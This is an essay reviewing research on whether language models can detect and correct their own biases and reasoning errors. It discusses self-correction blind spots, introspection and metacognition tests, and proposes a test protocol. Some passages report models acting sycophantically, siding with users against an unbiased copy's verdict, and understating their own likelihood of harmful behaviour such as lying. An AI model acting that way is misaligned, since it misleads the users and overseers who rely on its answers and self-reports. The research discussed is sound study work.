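The models sometimes consulted a copy of themselves without being shown how. After the request to ignore race and gender, Qwen did this in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They hardly ever did it after a request not to discriminate. The questions they sent were often badly blinded. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but after the request to ignore them, it left in a gendered pronoun 33% of the time, and Qwen did so 78% of the time. Both models also sometimes left out the question itself, even though the copy could not see the rest of the conversation.

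The researchers then wrote the question to the copy themselves, with the details properly removed, and showed each model the copy's reply. Both models mostly adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blinded baseline than with no intervention, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

In the disputes, the copy saw "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "me" and "them". The models accepted its verdict at these rates:

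| | Copy sided with the user | Copy sided against the user | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% | 79% |

The three figures for Qwen are inconsistent, because an overall rate has to lie between the two rates it combines. Still, both models accepted the copy's verdict less often when it went against the user.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic, since they had an unbiased answer in front of them and overrode it. In the disputes, an override in the user's favour is unjustified, because the only information the model has and the copy lacks is which person is the user. But an override can be unjustified without being knowingly sycophantic. A manager who sees the blinded score of 64 may still give 70 because the candidate strikes her as impressive, and sincerely deny that gender influenced her. The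 models answered in one word, so they gave no reasoning that might show whether they knew. The effect is also fairly small. GPT-4.1 overrode the copy 17% of the time even when the copy favoured the user, and 24% of the time when it didn't, so at most 7 percentage points of that 24% look like favouritism.

Whether consulting a copy counts as self-correction depends on how much the model does itself. In the main experiment, the researchers removed the biasing details and asked the question, and the model only had to accept an answer. That is an outside aid, like the company policy of deleting university names. A model that decides to consult a copy and removes the details itself is closer to the manager who asks a colleague to delete them. Both models sometimes did this, but only a request that named race and gender reliably prompted it.

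A copy has one advantage over a colleague in that it has the same weights as the model and so applies the same standards. But its answer is text that anyone with access to the model could have obtained, so the model doesn't need privileged access to use it. The model might also accept the copy's answer as it would accept a calculator's, without noticing that its own answer was biased.

### Errors in the model's own words

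The two models Christian and Mazor tested could not reason before answering, and both are old by current standards. A model might be able to correct itself but do so only when something prompts it. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on reasoning errors, where early results were discouraging. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made their answers worse. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no cases of prompted models successfully correcting themselves using their own feedback, except in tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

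A model that leaves an error alone may not know any better, or it may know better and not use what it knows. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, presented models with the same error in two places. In the simplest case, someone asks for 1 + 1, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Everything else is the same except the markers that tell the model who is speaking. Tsui then counted how often the model reached the right answer, and defined the *self-correction blind spot* as:

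blind spot = 1 − (share corrected when the error is the model's ÷ share corrected when it is the user's)

If a model corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28.4% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284 ÷ 0.80 = 64.5%. The average blind spot was also 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without special training in reasoning, for errors ranging from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

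Despite its name, this differs from the bias blind spot in people, which concerns how biased they believe they are. Most of the errors were also the model's own only in that they appeared in its reply. Tsui put them there, and few of these models would have produced "1 + 1 = 3" by themselves. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models that had made them, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. The models evidently knew enough to catch those errors, but may not have known the answer in the other cases.

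#### What causes the gap

Tsui attributes the blind spot to assistants learning from polished answers. In typical collections of sample conversations, more than half of the examples contain no word such as "Wait" or "However" that could introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains between 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included errors and their correction, its blind spot fell by 76% on average. On one set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 to 0.35. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the training can't have taught the model much arithmetic.

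Adding the word "Wait" after the error was even more effective, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average without any training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui also found a pattern in the activations of two small models that distinguishes an error in the user's message from one in the model's reply. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

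Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical explanation for the blind spot in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the activations, which each step of writing may enlarge or shrink. Multiplying the effects of all the steps gives a matrix, and its *spectral radius* ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, determines whether disturbances grow when the matrix is applied repeatedly. They argue that a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then never fades and the model comes to treat it as normal. They consider a user's error harmless because it enters as text.

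That doesn't match Tsui's experiment, in which both errors enter as text and only the speaker differs. The treatment of "Wait" has a more basic problem. Petrova and Vejsiu's theorem states that a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the activations, κ, is large enough:

κ > (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ)

But wherever there is a blind spot, ρ is at least 1 and the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word with any effect would work. The proof derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold. For now, the explanation from training data has much better support.

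#### Correcting without a mention

The apparent size of the gap also depends on what counts as a correction. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, planted a false step such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They gave credit only if it named the step and rejected it. Qwen2.5-72B did so in 16.7% of mathematics problems. When they repeated the false step word for word in a block labelled as the system's memory, the figure rose to 70%. Repeating it inside the model's own reasoning added only about 7 points, and warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. Moving the claim to an outside source made a significant difference, of between 23 and 93 points, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

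The final answers, however, did not change significantly. The models often recalculated correctly without mentioning the false step, the reverse of System A, which announces a correction it hasn't made. Judging these models by what they wrote would have underrated them. Tsui's blind spot result avoids this problem because it depends on the final answer.

Reasoning models do better on both measures. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative. A negative blind spot means that a model corrected its own errors slightly more often than the user's. In a small test by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 rejected the false step every time, wherever it appeared.

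### Changing the right answers

*Self-Correction Bench* contains only wrong answers, so it can't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right one. A model that reverses every answer has no more self-knowledge than one that never does. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds of change. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k the share of right answers that it gives up, then:

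change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

The result depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers but changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell slightly. With up to 1,024 tokens, those rates were 43.2% and 13.6%. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or 5.7 percentage points.

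Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's activations to make its answers steadier when it responded without reasoning. The model stopped giving up right answers, but its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Without reasoning, it seems to have had a single tendency to change its answers, whether they were right or wrong. When the models could finish their reasoning, the internal signals that predicted a correction no longer helped to predict which right answers they would give up. This is consistent with reasoning helping a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Even with full replies, though, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

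Attempts to reduce sycophancy face the same trade-off. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that a model trained or steered to resist users may also stop responding to real evidence from them. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports a milder side effect. Instructions not to defer to the user's mistaken belief reduced shifts from a right answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points, but two of the three models also shifted from a right answer to an uncertain one more often, by up to 9.4 points.

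### Whether the ability is the model's own

The word "Wait" gives a model no information about where an error is, or whether there is one, so the model must already have whatever it uses to find and fix the error. To that extent the ability is the model's own, just as a student who finds a slip when the teacher says "check that again" already knew how to do the sum. A fair test for people would look for what they can do in reasonably favourable conditions, and a one-word reminder is only a little help.

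In Wilson and Brekke's terms, the model already has the ability to adjust, but the person who adds "Wait" supplies the awareness. The model therefore deserves credit for being able to correct the error, but not for noticing it. The instruction to ignore gender gives the model more help, because it also names the bias.

Many reasoning models write the reminder themselves. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, began with "Wait" after 72.5% of the errors that Tsui planted in its solutions to school mathematics problems. If it wrote "Wait" just as often after correct solutions, the word would reflect a habit of checking rather than show that the model had detected a mistake. That habit would still be useful, as it is for careful people.

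The trained model learned its ability from 5,306 examples, but the ability can still reasonably be called its own, as it would be for Sellier's students, who learned to resist confirmation bias in a classroom. Unlike the trained model, the original Llama didn't yet have the habit of checking its arithmetic, though it could do much of the arithmetic and could learn to check it.

### From arithmetic to bias

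None of this shows that a model can correct a *bias*. A model that rereads "1 + 1 = 3" has all the information it needs to see the error, but rereading a score of 70 doesn't reveal that gender added 6 points. For that, the model would need to know that it would otherwise have given 64, which Christian and Mazor's models could not work out.

More thinking does not seem to be enough to correct a bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 management decisions, each with and without an irrelevant detail, such as an arbitrary number that might act as an *anchor* and pull an estimate towards it. Nobody told the models about the bias. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and none became reliably less biased as it thought for longer. The range of thinking lengths was limited, since Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620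 tokens of thought and GPT-5.1 fewer than 120. Asking the models to restate every number before answering reduced the anchor's effect on all five relevant items, but only by about a tenth, which could be chance.

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that clearly went in the same direction as in people. The way a choice was framed also affected the models, but in the opposite direction. Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed the models past neutral. If so, they already overcorrect, and warning them about the human bias could make them overcorrect more.

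Pointing out the bias works better in some settings. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to choose the better of two answers when something irrelevant, such as length or an invented citation, favoured one of them. They then asked each model to check its choice for that bias and decide again. This improved the results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. Yin's team argue that bias should be easier to fix than faulty reasoning, because the model can already judge fairly and only needs a prompt to do so.

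Invented citations were the hardest case for Claude Opus 4.6. It chose correctly 78.8% of the time without help, 84.4% after reviewing its choice, and 90.6% when the researchers warned it before it chose. The review corrected only 28 of its 106 mistakes. In the rest, it typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim was false, but still said its choice was unbiased. Kornblith would predict much the same of a judge who reviews her own reasons.

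When Yin and colleagues told Claude that the choice under review came from another model, the results changed by less than one percentage point, so there was no sign that Claude tended to protect its own verdicts. Claude could also evidently find some biases without being told which to look for. Asking it to look for "any systematic bias" worked as well as naming the bias when that was a preference for the first answer or for a positive tone, but for invented citations the gain was 2 points instead of 5.6.

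These gains are hard to interpret, however, because only the wrong answers in the citation test had citations. A judge that became suspicious of citations would score better, even if it also rejected good answers for having them. System C would pass a test like that. Researchers could check whether a model had overcorrected by putting citations on some of the right answers, or by comparing each choice with the one the model makes when neither answer has a citation.

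Telling a model about biases can make its answers more biased. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes an attempt to improve models' financial choices by giving them the main findings of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on how people depart from rationality. Rational answers fell by about 29% and humanlike errors rose by about 20%. Perhaps the models copied the human errors described to them. Simply telling the models to act as rational investors helped a little.

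Sometimes a model has little or no bias to correct. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models with emotional stories that the rules declared irrelevant. The stories moved the models' decisions by less than 0.2%, whether or not the prompt told the models to ignore them. Most people do worse, but as with the attentive Ohio State students, this result isn't evidence of self-correction.

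When current models have a large bias, a warning may remove only part of it. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?* (2026), four models estimated the value of the same cheap necklace in different photographs. Claude Fable 5 valued it 3.32 times as highly in a formal photograph as in one taken in a yard. With an instruction meant to remove the bias, the ratio fell to 2.58. An unbiased ratio would be 1, so about two thirds of the excess remained. The instruction made no reliable difference for GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 or Kimi K3, but the experiment had ten or fewer answers per condition and could easily have missed a modest effect.

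## What evidence would separate self-correction from imitation

A model's admission of bias is evidence that it noticed the bias only if a model that hadn't noticed would be less likely to write the same admission. The bigger the difference in likelihood, the stronger the evidence. The same is true of any other sign of self-correction.

### How much a result is worth

To put numbers on this, suppose that a hiring system is one of two things. It may be an agent in the reflective sense, which monitors its judgements and corrects them for that reason. Or it may be an imitator, which has only learned what noticing and correcting look like. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

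odds of an agent after the result = odds before × (share of agents that produce the result ÷ share of imitators that produce it)

The percentages in the following illustration are invented, and each case starts from even odds. In the first case, the system admits that it may be biased. In the second, engineers plant a new bias without telling the system, which either corrects its scores by the right amount or fails to.

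| Result | Agents | Imitators | Ratio | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits possible bias | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 50% → 51% |
| Corrects the planted bias | 40% | 2% | 20 | 50% → 95% |
| Fails to correct it | 60% | 98% | 0.61 | 50% → 38% |

If a system corrects its own bias, that is strong evidence of agency, even though most agents would fail to do it. A failure is fairly weak evidence against agency, and a good test will probably have this asymmetry, since people often fail to correct their own biases.

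Repeating a weak test doesn't help much. An imitator's admissions all come from the same trained habit, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. Ten admissions would raise the probability that the system is an agent to 63% only if they were independent. Two people can also agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the system, because they started with different probabilities. Someone who began by giving the system a 1% chance of being an agent would give it only about 17% after the successful correction.

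Nobody knows the real percentages of agents and imitators that would produce this result. Researchers can estimate the figure for imitators by building some, such as a model trained only to write admissions of bias or a program that subtracts a fixed number of points. The figure for agents is harder to estimate because people are the only undisputed examples, and they differ from language models in many other ways. The most practical way to raise the first percentage relative to the second is to make the result harder for an imitator to produce.

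### Tests without words

Researchers who study animals can't rely on self-reports, so they look for self-monitoring in behaviour. Robert Hampton (2001) showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from others. On some trials a monkey could decline the test and take a less attractive food instead. According to the summary in *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, the monkeys remembered less after longer delays and declined the test when the delay was long. When they had the option to decline, their accuracy stayed high even after long delays.

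The fact that the monkeys declined some tests proves little by itself, because they might have learned a rule to decline after a long delay. But having the option to decline also improved their accuracy. If the length of the delay were their only cue, the tests they accepted after a long delay would have been no easier for them than the ones they declined, and their accuracy wouldn't have improved. They seem to have declined when they had forgotten.

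*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reviews criticisms of experiments in which animals can decline a test. One is that animals learn to associate certain cues with failure. To test this, researchers have changed the task to see whether animals decline in the new one too, or withheld rewards until the end of a block of trials so that the animals can't learn from each trial. Another criticism is that a monkey that has forgotten the picture isn't drawn to any answer, so it declines by default. Researchers can rule this out by having the monkey decide whether to take the test before it begins.

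The psychologist Josef Perner raises the hardest objection, which is that being uncertain differs from knowing that one is uncertain. A monkey could decline because uncertainty makes it anxious, without representing its own uncertainty. Subias and colleagues think brain studies help here. Monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, knew the answer but behaved as if they didn't. This suggests that judgements about memory depend on a separate process from memory itself. The review reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. It also warns against dismissing an animal for using outside cues, since people may rely on them too when judging what they know.

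Ackerman (2025) adapted the idea to language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In one game, a model could answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was to get as many right answers as possible as a team. A model that can tell what it knows should pass on the questions it would get wrong. But a model could also do this just by recognising questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for cues such as topic and length. With these controls, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer was at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Few models showed an effect on all four sets, though newer ones generally did better.

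In another game, Ackerman told a model that its previous answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose again. To give a different answer reliably, the model had to work out what it would have said. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told the first answer was wrong than when told it had been lost in transmission. The effect was modest, but none of the alternative explanations Ackerman tested accounted for it in the GPT models.

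A similar game could test for bias. A hiring model might be allowed, for a small penalty, to send a file to a reviewer who doesn't know the candidate's gender. If it sent the files in which gender had most affected its score, that would be better evidence that it noticed its bias than any number of admissions. Researchers would have to separate this ability from skill at scoring. Liu and colleagues describe a measure from psychology that does something similar for confidence. It takes how well a subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and divides that by how well the subject does the task.

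### Planting a habit

A model that declines to answer hard questions may have learned from human writing which questions are hard. Researchers can instead train a model into a new habit using only examples that never describe the habit, then ask the model about it, so that the training text doesn't contain the answer.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. When they asked a trained model how it approached choices between lotteries, it gave answers like "Risk-seeking", as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained on insecure code that stated, "The code I write is insecure." A model that merely repeated how assistants usually describe themselves would be unlikely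 to say this.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* concludes that the models must have used privileged access. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) leaves open the possibility that training a model to take risks also trains it to call itself risk-seeking. The model's description could then be accurate without any monitoring.

The results in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) fit this possibility. The researchers repeated Betley's experiments on open models and showed that adding a single fixed pattern to the activations could replace the training. With this pattern, 87% of a model's answers about its insecure code showed awareness of the habit, compared with 85% after a small amount of training. The patterns for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and the figure was only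 10% to 22% when the researchers used one in place of the other.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes an earlier result of this kind as a sign that models describe their habits partly through the mechanism that detects injected thoughts. A simpler explanation is that the pattern makes words about risk more likely whatever the question. This could easily affect the answers, since many of the questions asked for a single word, such as "risk" or "safety". Researchers could check by asking the altered model what a typical investor prefers. If it again answered "risk", its answers about itself would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

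This explanation works less well for Plunkett's experiment, in which models reported five random weights for each of 100 imaginary people. A general pull towards one word can't produce so many different numbers. Atkinson and colleagues also found that a model can learn a habit before it can describe it accurately. They ran a version of Plunkett's experiment on Qwen3-32B and tested the model during training. Early on, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences it was learning, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

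The difference seems to depend on where the network stores the preferences. When Atkinson's team removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later version responded five or six layers earlier than the early one. They then restricted training to the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a smaller model that hadn't learned to describe its preferences, and its reports became markedly more accurate. The team suggest that the mechanisms that put things into words can't reach a preference stored too late in the network.

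They also compared 32 accurate self-reporters with 32 inaccurate ones by measuring how far the same parts of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the accurate group averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate group 0.08. The groups overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a model's report is inaccurate. An accurate model with a low score might be what the team call a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but doesn't come from the process it describes.

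In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) exclude imitation more thoroughly by keeping human language out of training. They trained pairs of simple agents to cooperate using a vocabulary of seven signals. The environment echoed each agent's signal back to it, and the agents learned to detect when the echo differed from what they had meant to send. They could not have copied this from human writing. But the designers supplied the echo, and detecting a garbled signal is closer to what an error-correcting code does than to examining a judgement for bias.

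### Comparison with outsiders

Planted habits may also be easier to report than the tendencies a model acquires in ordinary training. Blandfort and Pawar studied the latter, using nine evaluations of behaviour such as discrimination, giving way to users and lying under pressure. For each of 12 models, they compared the model's predictions of its own behaviour with predictions from other sources:

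| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

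The discrimination results are especially relevant because models differed a lot in how they treated demographic groups, so each had something distinctive to know about itself. Yet when models worked from a description, their predictions had a correlation of −0.11 with their behaviour. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.26, whether they were asked about themselves or about AI agents in general.

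The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave figures for harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. This resembles the bias blind spot in people, although it covers other bad behaviour as well as bias.

### Beliefs, answers and conflict

HOT-3 is one of the possible signs of consciousness that Patrick Butlin and colleagues drew from scientific theories in 2023. An AI has it if a general mechanism for forming beliefs and selecting actions guides its behavior, and if the AI readily updates its beliefs in response to self-monitoring. This is close to reflective agency, whether or not it indicates consciousness. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tested models for both parts of HOT-3 in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026).

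They gave models questions with conflicting information. A prompt might state that the capital of France is New York and then ask what the capital is. The researchers treated the model's representations of Paris and New York as competing beliefs, and its final answer as an action. They measured the strength of each belief, which they call *belief dominance*, as follows:

1. Record the activations at one layer while the model writes one token of its reasoning.
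2. Start a separate run with the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and put the recorded activations in place of those for "x".
3. Let the model continue. Score 1 if it mentions Paris and 0 if it doesn't, using several insertion points to make the reading more reliable.
4. Average the scores over the layers and tokens studied.

Subtracting the score for New York from the score for Paris shows which belief is stronger. When the prompt asserted the false answer instead of just asking the plain question, the typical difference fell from 0.61 to 0.21 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.45 to −0.35 for Gemma 3 27B. Both models shifted further towards the false answer when the prompt attributed it to Encyclopaedia Britannica than when the prompt attributed it to an anonymous Reddit post.

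To test whether these representations affect the answer, the researchers strengthened the one the model had not chosen. This shifted the model towards the other answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction, compared with 50% by chance. These figures include shifts too small to change the model's answer. With a slightly stronger intervention, the answer changed in 28% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they added random noise. The representations clearly influence the answer, but this intervention usually didn't change it.

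#### Predicting belief strength

The team then tested self-monitoring by showing each model 30 prompts, labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant a belief had been, and asking it to label new ones. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Where the two models' scores differed, each was better at predicting its own than the other's. When the researchers injected a representation of the false answer, Gemma rated that belief as highly dominant in 47% of cases, up from 17%.

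Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers can match or beat the models at this task too, using only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". This shows that the models could have relied on the names, but it doesn't prove that they did, because the classifiers had up to 450 examples to learn from and the models only 30. It also doesn't directly explain why each model predicted itself better, though Song's observation that every model is most like itself might. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that the injection may simply have changed the content the model was reading, without any separate monitoring process.

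#### Conflict and instructions

The last experiment concerned conflict between beliefs. If a and b are the dominance of the two beliefs at one point in the reasoning, then:

conflict = a × b × (1 − |a − b|)

Two beliefs at 0.5 give a conflict of 0.25, while beliefs at 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.018. The prompts also instructed the model to trust either the user or its own knowledge if a conflict arose. When told to trust the user, Llama adopted the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% and 7% of those cases, respectively. Steinmetz Yalon's team suggest that the model tracks its internal conflict and relies more on the instruction when the conflict is high.

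A simpler explanation is that the instruction may have more effect when the model's two beliefs are nearly balanced, just as a small weight has more effect on nearly balanced scales. This wouldn't require the model to monitor the conflict between them. The same explanation could account for the researchers' further evidence. When they artificially raised the conflict in cases where Llama had answered correctly, this made it switch in 10.3% of cases if the instruction favoured the false answer, but in only 1.4% if the instruction opposed it. A model told to trust the user is probably already closer to switching, so the same push will have more effect. A stronger test would block the conflict signal, leave both beliefs unchanged, and check whether the instruction lost its extra influence.

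The study's definitions also limit what it can establish about agency. A "belief" is a concept that guides the response, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. A strong representation of New York could mean that the model thinks New York is the capital or that it is keeping track of what the user said. Bilgrami would not count either as a belief without some readiness to accept criticism. An "action" is a piece of text, and the researchers treat language models as agents from the start, so the results can't show whether the models are agents. The findings come closest to the modest form of intentionality on Dung's list, which requires only beliefs. The findings don't show a model judging its own beliefs by a standard it accepts.

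### A protocol for bias

These designs would be more powerful in combination. Suppose engineers train a hiring model to give extra points to applications that arrive on a Tuesday, a bias that nobody would guess. The extra points vary from file to file, so subtracting a fixed amount won't remove them. The employer's rules, and the model's own statements about fair hiring, treat the day as irrelevant. A test of self-correction could then have six parts:

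1. *A measured bias.* The researchers score each file with and without the date to get its blinded baseline. They also train a control model on similar examples without the bias.
2. *Unprompted detection.* Nobody mentions bias. The model can pass files to a second reviewer at a small cost, and should pass on those in which the date has added most. The control model should show no such pattern.
3. *Correction of the right size.* The model may revise its scores but can't see the blinded ones or consult a blinded copy of itself.
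4. *A blocked signal.* The researchers find the activations that carry information about the date's effect on the score, and erase that information. If the correction depended on it, the correction should stop.
5. *A new bias.* The engineers replace the preference for Tuesdays with one for a certain font, and give the model no further training in correction.
6. *An outside model.* Another model gets the same files, scores and instructions, and tries to make the same corrections.

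For the third part, a simple measure is:

share of bias removed = 1 − |revised score − blinded score| ÷ |first score − blinded score|

If the first score is 70 and the blinded score is 64, a revised score of 64 removes the whole bias and 67 removes half of it. System A stays at 70 and System B overshoots to 58, so both are still 6 points from the blinded score and get 0 for correction.

Different parts of the test rule out different kinds of imitation. A model that only writes admissions fails the third part. A hidden filter that deletes the date can pass the third part but should fail when the bias concerns fonts. A model that infers its bias from visible patterns in the scores may pass the first five parts, but the outside model should then do about as well. That result would count against privileged access but not against noticing, since the manager who finds her bias in old shortlists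 has still noticed it.

Blocking the signal is the hardest part. The model may use the same activations to produce the bias and to detect it. If so, erasing them would remove both, and the score would fall to 64 with nothing left to correct. So the researchers must check that the first score is still 70, and that erasing unrelated information doesn't stop the correction. The monkey studies had a similar requirement, since researchers could have learned nothing about monitoring from damage that also destroyed the memories.

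Earlier studies cover much of this piecemeal, and the parts bear on different views of agency:

| Part | Work so far | View it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Measured bias | Done by Christian and Mazor for existing biases; Plunkett and colleagues planted known preferences | None by itself |
| Unprompted detection | Partly done: Arcuschin's team searched models' reasoning for mentions of bias, and Ackerman tested whether models act on what they know | Korsgaard's, on which a reflective agent can step back from an influence |
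| Correction of the right size | Tried by Christian and Mazor, whose two models failed without a blinded copy | Fleig-Goldstein's, since his meta-reflection test looks for adaptation to changed conditions |
| Blocked signal | Related work only: Atkinson and colleagues removed trained layers, which held the preferences themselves, and Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues raised a conflict signal | The functional view, on which monitoring must cause the correction |
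| New bias | Partly done: Plunkett's training in accurate reporting carried over to other preferences, but it involved no correction | McGeer and Pettit's, on which an agent represents a rule as a rule |
| Outside model | Done by Blandfort and Pawar for predictions of behaviour | The dispute over privileged access, more than any view of agency |

A system could be an agent by Dung's or List's standards even if it failed every part of the test, and passing every part would not be enough to satisfy Zakharova.

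The value of a pass would also depend on how developers trained the model. If they used the protocol as a training exercise, more imitators would learn to pass it. In the invented example, a successful correction raised the probability that the model was an agent from 50% to 95% because only 2% of imitators could make it. If 30% could, it would raise the probability only to 57%. The researchers would therefore have to keep the planted biases secret and regularly replace them with kinds that were not in the model's training.
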